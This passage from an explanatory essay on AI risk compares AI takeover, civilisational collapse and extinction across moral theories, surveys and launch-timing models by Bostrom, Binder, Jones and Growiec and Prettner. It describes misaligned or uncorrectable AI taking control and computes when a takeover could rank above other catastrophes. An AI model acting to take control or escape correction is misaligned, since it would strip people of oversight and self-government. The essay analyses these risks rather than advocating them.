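Greaves notes that the total view naturally implies that extinction is enormously bad, but that this follows much less clearly from person-affecting views. She adds that people who doubt that extinction is so bad may still see a permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe. They would need a benchmark other than extinction, so the value scale, which runs from extinction to the expected future, would be of little use to them.

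### When value has an upper limit

On a **bounded view**, extra happiness adds less and less value as total value approaches a limit. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi support this view with the example of a utopia of 100 billion free and happy people. Few of us would give up that utopia for a gamble with a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better, however good it was.

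One way to model such a limit is with the function tanh, which rises steeply and then flattens out just below 1:

value = tanh(total wellbeing ÷ *S*)

Here *S* sets how soon the curve flattens. Suppose *S* is the wellbeing of 8 billion happy people over a million years. The people under AI control have twice that, so their future is worth tanh(2), or 0.96. The free future in space is worth almost 1, and the collapse is worth 0.90 because there is a 10% chance that nobody rebuilds. The takeover is therefore better than the collapse, even though the future under AI control contains only a millionth of the free future's wellbeing. If *S* were ten times as large, the takeover would be worth only 0.20, and the collapse would again be better than the takeover.

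Oddly, this view makes how much good we can do depend on how much happiness already exists elsewhere, including in ancient societies and alien civilisations. MacAskill and Assadi argue that if the universe already contains vast populations, our choices change total happiness only slightly, and over such a small change the curve relating happiness to value is almost straight. Someone with a bounded view might then act much as a totalist would, and rank the collapse far ahead of the takeover.

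MacAskill and Assadi find a limit on badness much less plausible than a limit on goodness. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad, while a utopia with ten times as many people doesn't seem ten times as good. But if goodness has a limit and badness doesn't, extinction could be better than survival. People could eventually reach about 10²² star systems. If a utopia in one of them came close to the limit, a future that used all of them to cause suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future would be good. Even a 1 in 10²² chance of that future could then make extinction preferable. MacAskill and Assadi treat this as a problem for the bounded view. The takeover's high rank is also fragile on this view, because the ranking assumes that the AI systems cause no suffering elsewhere.

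### Objections from individuals

T. M. Scanlon's **contractualism** is a theory about how people should treat each other. An act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it, and each person can object only on their own behalf. Existing people can object to pain, early death and the trauma of watching their world end, but nobody can object on behalf of civilisation or of people who will never exist. On this view, if everyone freely chose not to have children, nobody would be wronged.

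Contractualists usually compare the strongest individual objections instead of adding them up. Someone who loses political power but lives comfortably has a weaker objection than someone who dies. Someone who starves has a stronger objection than someone of the same age who dies asleep. An act that caused the collapse would therefore be worse than one that caused painless extinction, even though 3 billion people would survive the collapse. Violent extinction would be slightly worse than the collapse, because its victims would also know that nobody would outlive them.

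Critics reply that nothing in contractualism prevents possible people from having a claim to exist. If they have one, extinction would face a vast number of new objections, each about the loss of a whole life. The theory's tolerance of painless extinction therefore depends on a disputed claim about who can object.

Other philosophers think humanity's survival matters for reasons that have little to do with the number of happy lives. Johann Frick argues in *On the survival of humanity* (2017) that humanity has value in itself, and that trying to sustain it is the fitting response. Samuel Scheffler points out that valuing something is closely connected with wanting it to last. Songs, friendships, family celebrations and jokes would all disappear with us. By this standard, the collapse is far better than either extinction, and the amount of pain makes little difference to what disappears.

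An AI takeover is harder to rank. *‘Humanity’*, a philosophical paper on what the word means, suggests that most people think of humanity as something like a corporate body, separate from its members, rather than simply as all living humans. Humanity in this sense might not survive a takeover that left every person alive if it must direct its own affairs to exist, but it would survive if songs and friendships are enough.

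Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species will come from the last generations' own attachments and projects. He thinks impartial reasons will probably eventually favour extinction. Our descendants might then have to choose between loyalty to what they love and an impartial duty to end it.

| View | Order, best to worst | When a prolonged collapse is worse than painless extinction |
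|---|---|---|
| Total | Collapse, takeover, painless extinction, violent extinction | If the lives that follow are bad on the whole |
| Person-affecting, counting people alive now | Takeover, collapse, painless extinction, violent extinction | If survivors' lives are barely worth living |
| Bounded, with the smaller *S* | Takeover, collapse, painless extinction, violent extinction | If the lives that follow are bad on the whole |
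| Contractualist | Takeover, painless extinction, collapse, violent extinction | Whenever it causes agonising deaths |
| Humanity valuable in itself | Collapse first; the takeover's place depends on what "humanity" means | Not while humanity and what it values survive |

### What the public thinks

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction that most people would see a bigger difference between peace and near-extinction than between near-extinction and extinction. They replaced his wars with unspecified catastrophes and lowered the smaller death toll from 99% to 80%, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants ranked the outcomes from best to worst. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which difference was greater. The researchers counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they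 chose the difference between the 80% catastrophe and extinction.

The samples were 1,251 British adults, 855 American adults, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Each participant saw one version of the question.

| Version | British | American | Students | Existential-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
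| Victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Prompt to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the distant future unless something draws their attention to it. The sterility result is weaker evidence for the focus on victims, because the increase among Americans was not statistically significant. They also infer that the quality of the future matters, since the utopia version had a much larger effect than the prompt alone. But people who read that version also learned that humanity would definitely recover, while the prompt mentioned only the possibility, so this certainty may explain some of the increase.

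A low percentage on the basic question doesn't show that most people hold an equivalence view. Suppose someone counts each 1% of deaths as one unit of badness and the loss of the future as *F* more units. Going from no catastrophe to 80% dead adds 80 units, and going from 80% to 100% adds 20 + *F*. That person would find extinction uniquely bad only if *F* were above 60, so the majority who didn't find it uniquely bad would include people who saw a real but smaller further loss.

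More recently, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed people in the United States and China. In each sample, 66% to 70% said that extinction within 100 years would be bad, and 7% to 9% said it would be good. Participants thought painful extinction was worse than painless extinction but tended to consider both bad. This fits further-loss views, but also an equivalence view on which early death is a harm even without pain. The reasons people endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations, which go beyond an equivalence view.

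The median American estimated a 5% chance of extinction this century but thought the chance would have to be 30% for prevention to be society's top priority. Coleman and colleagues asked half of the 1,000 people in an experiment to consider a city of a million people first. That half set a median threshold of 9.5%, compared with 20% for the others, but gave extinction no more priority over issues such as healthcare than the others did. A short course in expected value didn't change people's priorities either. Most people therefore don't seem to set priorities by multiplying probability by badness, as a net-risk calculation does.

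In answering these questions, people never had to compare extinction with a takeover that left them alive. Their answers also can't show which moral theory is correct.

### Choosing when the right theory is uncertain

Someone unsure which moral theory is right can give each a **credence**, a probability of being correct. The most direct method multiplies the value each theory assigns to an action by the credence in that theory, then adds up the results. This requires a common unit of value across theories, and a theory with enormous stakes can dominate the total even if it is very unlikely to be true.

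Suppose hastening AI would lower the risk of the collapse by 10 percentage points and raise the risk of the takeover with survivors by 2 points. Suppose also that someone gives 70% credence to the person-affecting view and 30% to the total view.

On the person-affecting view, avoiding the collapse saves 265 billion good years (320 − 55), and the takeover costs 32 billion (320 − 288). Hastening AI is worth:

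0.10 × 265 − 0.02 × 32 = about 26 billion good years

On the total view, the collapse destroys a tenth of the future's value and the takeover destroys practically all of it:

0.10 × 0.10 − 0.02 × 1 = −0.01

The free future contains 1.6 × 10²² good years, so this is a loss of 1.6 × 10²⁰. The two theories disagree, and the method decides what to do:

| Method | Decision | Credence in the total view needed to hold AI back |
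|---|---|---|
| Add up good years | Hold back | About 1 in 6 billion |
| Majority vote in a moral parliament | Hasten | 50% |
| Give both theories equal stakes | Hasten | 89% |

Counting good years gives the two theories a natural common unit, because they agree about the value of a year in the life of someone alive today. But the person-affecting view then has almost no influence on the decision, even at 70% credence. Anyone could control the decision in the same way by inventing a theory with even larger stakes.

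In the moral parliament, the person-affecting view has 70 of 100 votes and wins. A simple vote doesn't reflect how much each side cares, so some versions let delegates bargain. The totalists might give up their votes on other questions in return for stricter safety rules before anyone builds the AI system.

The equal-stakes method sets the gap between the best and worst outcomes to 1 on each theory. On the person-affecting view that gap is 328 billion good years, so hastening AI scores 26 ÷ 328, or 0.079. On the total view it scores −0.01. With weights of 0.7 on the person-affecting view and 0.3 on the total view, the combined score is 0.7 × 0.079 − 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.05, which favours hastening. But this method gives a year of a living person's life about 50 billion times less weight on the total view than on the person-affecting view, and few totalists would accept that as a fair account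 of their view.

One compromise is to cap the total view's stakes at some multiple of the person-affecting view's. With these credences, hastening is the better choice only if the cap is below about 18 times. There is no agreed way to choose the cap. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists five ways to put rival theories on one scale and notes that philosophers disagree about which is right, or whether such comparisons mean anything.

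The method matters only when the theories rank the options differently. Hastening AI would be better on both views if it added less than 1 percentage point of takeover risk. On the person-affecting view, it would still be better with up to about 83 points of added risk if everyone lived comfortably under AI control after a takeover, but only up to about 8 points if the takeover killed everyone violently.

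## Published models that trade AI risk against other dangers

Several published models estimate the best moment to launch superintelligence, or the highest risk worth accepting. The highest acceptable chance of extinction ranges from 97% in one model to 0.001% in another, mostly because the models differ in what counts as a benefit or a disaster.

### Balancing safety work against background risk

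The simplest model comes from Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), which Bostrom cites as a minimalist treatment of the problem. It has two inputs: the yearly background risk, *h*, that something else destroys humanity, and the transition risk, *p*, that the launch itself ends in disaster. The transition risk falls as safety research advances. If people launch after *t* years:

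chance of a good outcome = e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*)

The first factor is the chance of surviving until the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. Waiting another year lowers the first and raises the second. The best time to launch is when the second is rising by the same percentage per year as the background risk *h* is lowering the first. If *p*, the chance that the launch goes badly, falls at a constant proportional rate *r*, that happens when *p* reaches *h* ÷ (*h* + *r*).

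Suppose the transition risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year (so *r* is 0.105), and the background risk is 0.1% a year. One year of research would cut the transition risk to 18% and raise the chance of a safe launch from 80% to 82%. That relative gain of 2.5% exceeds the 0.1% background risk, so it is better to wait. This remains true for about 29 years, until the transition risk has fallen to 0.9%. Waiting that long gives an overall 96% chance of a good outcome, compared with 80% for launching at once.

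The answer depends heavily on the background risk, *h*, which nobody knows. If *h* is 1% a year, the best wait is only 8 years, and people should launch at a transition risk of 8.7%. A government that feared its own destruction might use 1% even if humanity as a whole faced the lower background risk. It would then launch at about nine times the transition risk that was best for everyone.

The model also assumes that safety research keeps lowering the risk at a constant rate and that a successful launch ends the background risk. If AI removed only half of that risk, launching would be worth less and the best wait would be longer.

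### Counting the years of people alive now

Bostrom counts the remaining years of people alive today instead of humanity's chance of survival, so ageing becomes the main background danger. With an average of 40 years left, people face a death rate of 2.5% a year, 25 times the background risk in the first example above.

His starting model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that an aligned superintelligence would develop treatments that gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

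(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. More generally, let *d*₀ and *d*₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the quality of life. Launching is then better if:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *d*₁) ÷ (*q*₁ × *d*₀)

The table shows how the limit changes. The last two rows discount later years of life at 3%, so 40 expected years count as 18 and 1,400 count as 33.

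| Life after a successful launch | Highest risk at which launching is better |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, as good as now | 97% |
| 60 years, as good as now | 33% |
| 60 years, twice as good | 67% |
| 1,400 years, as good as now, discounted | 44% |
| 1,400 years, twice as good, discounted | 72% |

The 97% limit therefore depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as the coming year of life. Most of the other limits are still far above the risks that people accept from any existing technology.

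When waiting can make AI safer, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*d*₀ − *d*₁) ÷ (*d*₀ + *r*). Without discounting, that gives these waiting times:

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 20% | If it starts at 50% | If it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 9 years | 18 years |
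| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast progress in reducing the risk both favour an early launch. If research lowers the risk by only 1% a year, too many people die while waiting for a small improvement, so under the formula it is best to launch at once, even with a 50% chance of killing everyone. If research lowers it by 90% a year, a short wait removes most of the risk. The best launch date is latest when progress falls between these extremes. Discounting at 3% lengthens these waits, for example from 9 years to 15 when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year.

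A more detailed version lets the pace of safety research change. Bostrom expects progress to be fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then test the real system and use it in their work. He assumes weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several slower years and then very little. He summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many cases the best plan is to pause for a few months to a few years once the system exists, and it can even be worth hurrying beforehand to reach this productive period sooner.

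He also adds safety tests, which replace the best launch date with a rule to launch if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In his model, a system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe passes each test 90% of the time, and one with a 20% chance passes 80% of the time, so a few tests can't reliably tell them apart.

Bostrom acknowledges that these results don't amount to a policy. Nobody can simply choose the launch date, and a badly designed pause could push the work into military programmes or less careful countries, or become permanent. The best date also differs between people, since someone old or seriously ill has less to lose from an early launch than someone young and healthy.

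Better medicine would also change the calculation. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years without superintelligence, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI. Waiting that long would then carry no more risk of death than waiting less than 10 years does now.

### Objections to Bostrom's model

Haggstrom objects that the model measures how long and how well people live, but not what they want. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, but Bostrom also accepts that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Bostrom allows for such caution by giving extra years less weight the more years someone already has. At his main setting, this lowers the undiscounted limit only from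 97% to 93%, still far above the 1% risk that Haggstrom expects most people to refuse.

He also thinks that launching superintelligence should require the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises the paper for not mentioning consent. This objection would stand even if the life expectancy figures were right, because everyone would be in the position of a patient whose surgeon needs permission to operate, however good the odds are.

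One reader of the forum version compared a 97% chance that everyone dies with a plan to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The simple model gives both the same value. The reader considered the plan horrific, and thought the gamble was even worse to anyone who cares about future generations, because the plan would leave survivors who could have children.

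Bostrom replied that the simple model shows when launching raises life expectancy but not which risks are acceptable, and that it leaves out how benefits and harms are distributed. He added that choosing people to kill may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same. These replies answer the charge that he endorses the plan, but not the point about future generations.

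Several readers argued that people alive today care whether humanity continues. Bostrom answered that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view the whole truth, but that it might be part of a more plausible moral view. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations.

Even people who care mainly about themselves could halve the risk of extinction by making a fairly small sacrifice for later generations. The reader who made the comparison with killing 97% of people also suggested assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for this purpose. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, people who care only about themselves do best to launch after 9 years, when the risk is 32%. If they give up a tenth of the resulting life expectancy, they can wait about 22 years, by which time the risk is 16%.

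The same reader worried that a model that recommends a three-year delay today might recommend the same next year, so the wait would never end. The formula doesn't have this problem, because by next year the risk will have fallen and the remaining wait will be two years. But Bostrom describes a political version of the problem, in which the people in charge are never very old or very ill and each new group may have its own reasons to delay.

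### Jones on growth and extinction

Before estimating how much to spend on reducing AI risk, the economist Charles Jones asked how much of that risk to accept in return for faster economic growth. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), as Bostrom summarises it, models a planner who decides how long to run an AI system that speeds up growth but has a constant annual chance of causing extinction. The best running time depends strongly on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

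A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. Suppose also that a year of life at today's standard is worth five times what a person consumes in it. The planner multiplies the chance that humanity survives by the value of a year of life after the AI is switched off.

- If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of value, the planner runs the AI for 50 years. Consumption rises almost 150-fold, and the total risk of extinction is 39%.
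- If extra consumption loses its value faster, so that a year of life can never be worth more than six, the planner stops after about 6 years, at a total risk of 6%.

In the second case, no amount of wealth would justify a risk above one in six, because even infinite wealth would make life only 20% better. But doubling the number of years lived at today's standard would double the value of a life and justify a risk of up to 50%. This is why, in Jones's model, the acceptable risk rises greatly if AI also lowers death rates. It also explains much of the gap between Bostrom's high limits and the low ones that economists can reach, since most of the benefit in his model comes from extra years.

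### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) divides the danger from "transformative AI" into stages. Such AI could do every economically valuable task better than people. Growiec and Prettner expect competition to push people into handing decisions over to it, because slow human judgement would hold back growth. They call this a takeover even if the AI is benevolent, so only their bad cases match the definition of AI takeover used here.

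The model's probability of doom has four parts: the chance that transformative AI arrives (*p*₁), that it takes over (*p*₂), that it is misaligned from the start (*p*₃), and that a system with good aims can't be corrected if those aims later go wrong (*p*₄).

*p*(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

If the four chances were 80%, 50%, 30% and 30%, misalignment at launch would contribute 12 percentage points to the total risk and later failure another 8.4. A model that included only misalignment at launch would leave out about two-fifths of that risk.

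They describe five ways things could go wrong:

- The AI system doesn't care about people at all.
- Its idea of human welfare leaves out something people need to survive, such as fresh water.
- Its idea of human welfare includes something deadly, such as a new addictive drug.
- Rapid growth has side effects that slowly become lethal.
- The system stops working after people have come to depend on it.

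The last case might be a recoverable catastrophe, since people could try to rebuild with their own labour. Some of the other cases would take decades to kill anyone, so the date of extinction matters as well as its probability.

Growiec and Prettner find the highest acceptable risk by comparing a future without takeover, where consumption grows by 1.75% a year, with one where a benevolent AI raises growth to 30%. They discount future wellbeing at 3% a year and give extinction a value of 0. The table shows their results for two assumptions about how quickly consumption loses its value.

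| | Each doubling adds the same value | Value approaches a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | 45% | 0.001% |
| Earliest acceptable date if extinction is certain | 42 years | 379 years |

They consider the right-hand column more realistic and conclude that people should usually not build such AI unless it is almost completely safe. Even on the assumptions in the left-hand column, they calculate that avoiding a 10% chance of immediate extinction would be worth giving up 87.5% of all consumption every year forever.

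The 0.001% figure is less reliable than it looks because it depends heavily on the assumed level of consumption. Their formula measures consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to stay alive, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At that level, more wealth can hardly improve life. If people instead consumed 50 times the minimum, the limit would be about 1.1%, a thousand times higher. The qualitative conclusion still holds, because 1.1% is lower than most estimates of AI risk that they cite.

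Another of their results can't be right. They report that, in the right-hand case, a 30% chance of immediate extinction followed by a 30% chance of later extinction is acceptable if the later extinction comes after at least 1,785 years. But if people should accept no more than a 0.001% chance of immediate extinction, no delay in the second danger could make a 30% chance of it acceptable.

Growiec and Prettner accept that AI could reduce other dangers by designing vaccines or enforcing nuclear disarmament, but point out that it could also help people make pathogens. They argue that the possible benefit is small in any case, because misaligned AI threatens extinction within decades, while humanity would survive the other risks for thousands of years or more on average. This comparison counts nuclear wars and pandemics only if they kill everyone. It leaves out wars that civilisation would survive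 but never fully recover from, although preventing such wars is one of the main benefits people claim for AI.

### When "doom" covers several outcomes

All these models simplify the worst case to a single outcome, and how much that matters depends on what they count. In Bostrom's model it barely matters. Suppose an AI takeover would spare half of humanity, and the survivors would live out their usual 40 years. A takeover is then worth an average of 20 years per person instead of 0, and launching raises life expectancy if:

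(1 − *x*) × 1,400 + *x* × 20 > 40

The limit rises only from 97.1% to 98.6%, because 20 years is little compared with 1,400. If the survivors also received the longer lives, launching would be better even if a takeover were certain.

The model by Growiec and Prettner gives permanent disempowerment the same value as extinction, and this assumption greatly affects its results. If people instead lost control but kept today's standard of living forever, with no other harm from losing power, the highest acceptable chance of that outcome would rise from 45% to 94% if each doubling of consumption adds the same value, and from 0.001% to 59% if value approaches a limit. The near-total rejection of risk in the 0.001% case therefore reflects an aversion to death. It is little help in judging a takeover that people survive in comfort, which someone might reject because of its effects on freedom or the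 long-term future.

A model that counts the long-term future needs both *m*, the takeover value, and *L*, the collapse loss. They fit easily into Binder's formula. If each background catastrophe destroys a share *L* of the future's value and a failed launch leaves a future worth *m*, the best time to launch is when the transition risk has fallen to:

*hL* ÷ [(1 − *m*) × (*hL* + *r*)]

Only *L* and *m* vary across the table. The background risk is 1% a year, and the transition risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year.

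| Collapse loss, *L* | Best wait if *m* = −1 | If *m* = 0 | If *m* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 36 years | 29 years | 20 years |
| 0.44 | 22 years | 15 years | 7 years |
| 1 | 15 years | 8 years | Launch at once |

Someone who treats every catastrophe as total would wait 8 years. If the background catastrophes were mostly wars from which people would probably recover (*L* = 0.10), the best wait would be 29 years, because each year of delay would risk much less. If AI systems would also prevent a successor as good as the AI-controlled future is bad, the best wait would be 36 years. Immediate launch is best only if the other dangers are about as bad as extinction and the future would keep more than half of its value under misaligned AI.

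## A full calculation with numbers

A net-risk calculation needs the probability of each outcome under each course of action. Many people have published probabilities for global disasters, but their estimates cover different events and different periods. Few asked how the risks would change if AI arrived sooner or later.

### What the published probabilities count

Toby Ord's estimates from 2020 are a common starting point. As Shulman and Thornley explain, his 10% estimate for AI combines a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe. His figures cover only existential catastrophes, so they leave out a war that kills billions and sets civilisation back a thousand years. Ord warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low.

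*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum post about Ord's book, doubts that anyone can be even that precise. It also asks which AI disasters the 10% covers. Ord writes mostly about a system that seizes control, but he mentions people deliberately misusing AI too. Rule by a dictator with perfectly obedient AI is not an AI takeover as defined here, so if the 10% includes such cases, it is too high for this calculation.

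In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds. Some were experts on the risks, and others were "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate predictions about the next year or two. The superforecasters' ranking of AI and nuclear war depended on the severity of the catastrophe, according to a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. They gave nuclear war a 4% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and AI a 2.13% chance. For reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people, they gave AI 0.38% and nuclear war 0.074%. By these estimates, roughly one AI catastrophe in six would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, compared with one nuclear catastrophe in 54.

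The tournament called the second threshold "extinction", but 4,000 people living near each other would exceed Rodriguez's estimate of a minimum viable population. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the strict biological meaning, that nobody is left. It also warns that the probability of avoiding extinction is not the probability of rebuilding civilisation, and that neither means much without a stated time period.

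Experts in the tournament were more worried about AI than superforecasters were, giving it a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 3% chance of causing extinction. Neither group has a clear claim to be right. The superforecasters' record covers short-term questions, mostly about politics and economics. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, and that 51% of the experts dropped out. The wording of a question can also change the answers. Members of the public gave a chance of extinction about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds ("1 in X") instead of a percentage. An employee of the institute thought this would affect the tournament's forecasters less, but nobody had tested it.

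A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the chance that AI would cause "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The survey's wording is closer to the definition of takeover used here, but it also includes people using AI to make a pathogen that kills everyone, which would be extinction without a successor.

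Individual estimates vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the probability of AI "doom" from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy), and notes that "doom" can mean extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects recent estimates of the chance of human extinction. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put it above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

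In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, instead examined how AI could kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, concludes that none of their scenarios could happen by accident and that all would be extremely hard to carry out. This is a reason for lower estimates of extinction, especially while people can still resist, but it is much weaker evidence about the chance of a takeover that leaves people alive.

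The most useful recent forecasts depend on how fast AI advances. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed experts in May and June 2026 about a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave AI a 2% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 in the slow scenario, and 10% in the rapid one. The forecast for such a catastrophe from any cause was 15% in the rapid scenario.

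These forecasts give little support to the claim that rapid AI would remove other dangers. In the rapid scenario, causes other than AI account for about 5 percentage points of risk. The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't report a total for the slow scenario, but the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the risk there to AI. If AI's 2 points are 30% of the total, the total is about 6.7%, and other causes account for 4.7 points, almost the same as in the rapid scenario. This inference is rough because medians needn't combine this way. But if experts had expected rapid AI to prevent most wars and pandemics, other causes should have accounted for far fewer points in the rapid scenario than in the slow one.

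The table compares the main figures. A dash means that no figure appears in the sources above.

| Who | What counts | By | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Destruction of long-term potential | 2120 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2.13% | 4% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% |
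| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 5% | – |
| Experts, 2026, slow AI | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2% | – |
| Experts, 2026, rapid AI | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 10% | – |

### Why these figures can't be added or subtracted

Subtracting the superforecasters' 0.38% from Ord's 10% is an unreliable way to estimate the chance that AI takes over without killing everyone. The result, 9.6%, combines one philosopher's view with the median forecast of 88 people, who would probably have given a much lower figure for takeover as well.

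The same subtraction can give an impossible answer for nuclear war. Ord puts the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe at 0.1%. A commenter on the tournament's announcement reports that its experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%. Subtracting the second figure from the first leaves −0.45% for existential catastrophes other than extinction. This is impossible because extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all kinds together.

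Subtracting one figure from another is safer when both come from the same group, but the result may not match any of the outcomes in the calculation. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 0.38% chance of causing extinction, which leaves about 1.75% for disasters with at least 5,000 survivors. Those disasters range from one that kills 900 million people and leaves most industry running to one that kills nearly everyone and causes a collapse. Neither of the superforecasters' figures includes a takeover that kills nobody.

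Adding the separate risks doesn't work well either. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median chances of extinction from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural events add up to 0.47%, but their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. They may have allowed for other dangers in the total, and the medians for separate questions don't have to add up to the median for the total.

Even if one person estimates every risk using the same definition, removing a risk lowers the total by less than its own probability, because something else might have destroyed humanity anyway. *Existential Risk Modelling with Continuous-Time Markov Chains* shows this with Ord's figures. If the risks are independent, the total is about 17.8%. Removing the 0.1% risk from nuclear war would lower that by 0.08 percentage points, and removing the 10% risk from AI would lower it by 9.1 points.

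Converting figures to a common period requires a further assumption about how the risk changes over time. A 10% risk over the next decade amounts to about 65% over a century if it is a constant background risk that recurs every decade, but stays at 10% if it is a transition risk confined to the first decade.

### An example with invented inputs

No published survey gives the probability of each of the four outcomes under two AI policies, so the example below uses invented probabilities, not forecasts. It assumes that at most one of the outcomes happens, that both columns cover the same period, and that faster AI would greatly reduce the other dangers. The last assumption is much more favourable to AI than the results of the 2026 survey.

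| Outcome | Faster AI | Slower AI | Deaths if it happens | Potential lost if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | 1% | 8% | 5 billion | *L* = 0.10 |
| Extinction without a successor | 0.2% | 1% | 8 billion | 1 |
| AI takeover | 5% | 2% | 4 billion | 1 − *m* = 1 |

The 5 billion deaths correspond to a very bad nuclear war, and the 4 billion to Greenblatt's estimate that a takeover would kill half of humanity on average. Suffering-dominated futures come in later. In billions, the expected deaths are:

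- Faster AI: 0.01 × 5 + 0.002 × 8 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.266
- Slower AI: 0.08 × 5 + 0.01 × 8 + 0.02 × 4 = 0.560

Faster AI would save 294 million lives in expectation. Now take the share of humanity's long-term potential that each course of action would destroy, with *L* at 0.10 and *m* at 0:

- Faster AI: 0.01 × 0.10 + 0.002 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.053
- Slower AI: 0.08 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 1 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.038

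Slower AI is now better by 0.015, even though the probabilities haven't changed. A collapse kills more people than a takeover in this example, but it destroys only a tenth as much of the future, so preventing collapses is worth much less.

With these values of *L* and *m*, the faster course would be worse however much protection AI provided. Without takeovers, the slower course would lose 0.008 to collapses and 0.010 to extinction. Even if faster AI removed both dangers, it would prevent a loss of only 0.018, while the additional takeover risk would add a loss of 0.03.

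### Where the ranking changes

Faster AI is better for the long-term future when the losses it prevents are larger than the loss from its additional takeover risk:

0.07*L* + 0.008 > 0.03 × (1 − *m*)

Here 0.07 is the reduction in the chance of a collapse, 0.008 is the reduction in the chance of extinction, and 0.03 is the increase in the chance of a takeover. The table gives the value of *m* at which the two courses are equally good. Faster AI is better if *m* is above that value.

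| Collapse loss, *L* | Break-even value of *m* |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.69 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.36 | −0.11 |
| 0.44 | −0.29 |

If *m* is 0, faster AI is better once *L* is above about 0.31. The earlier example of repeated collapses gave an *L* of 0.22, or 0.36 if any future that passed through a collapse was worth a fifth less. Slower AI is better by 0.0066 when *L* is 0.22, and faster AI is better by 0.0032 when it is 0.36. So two people could agree on every probability and on the value of a takeover but still disagree about AI policy because one of them expects survivors to rebuild a slightly worse civilisation.

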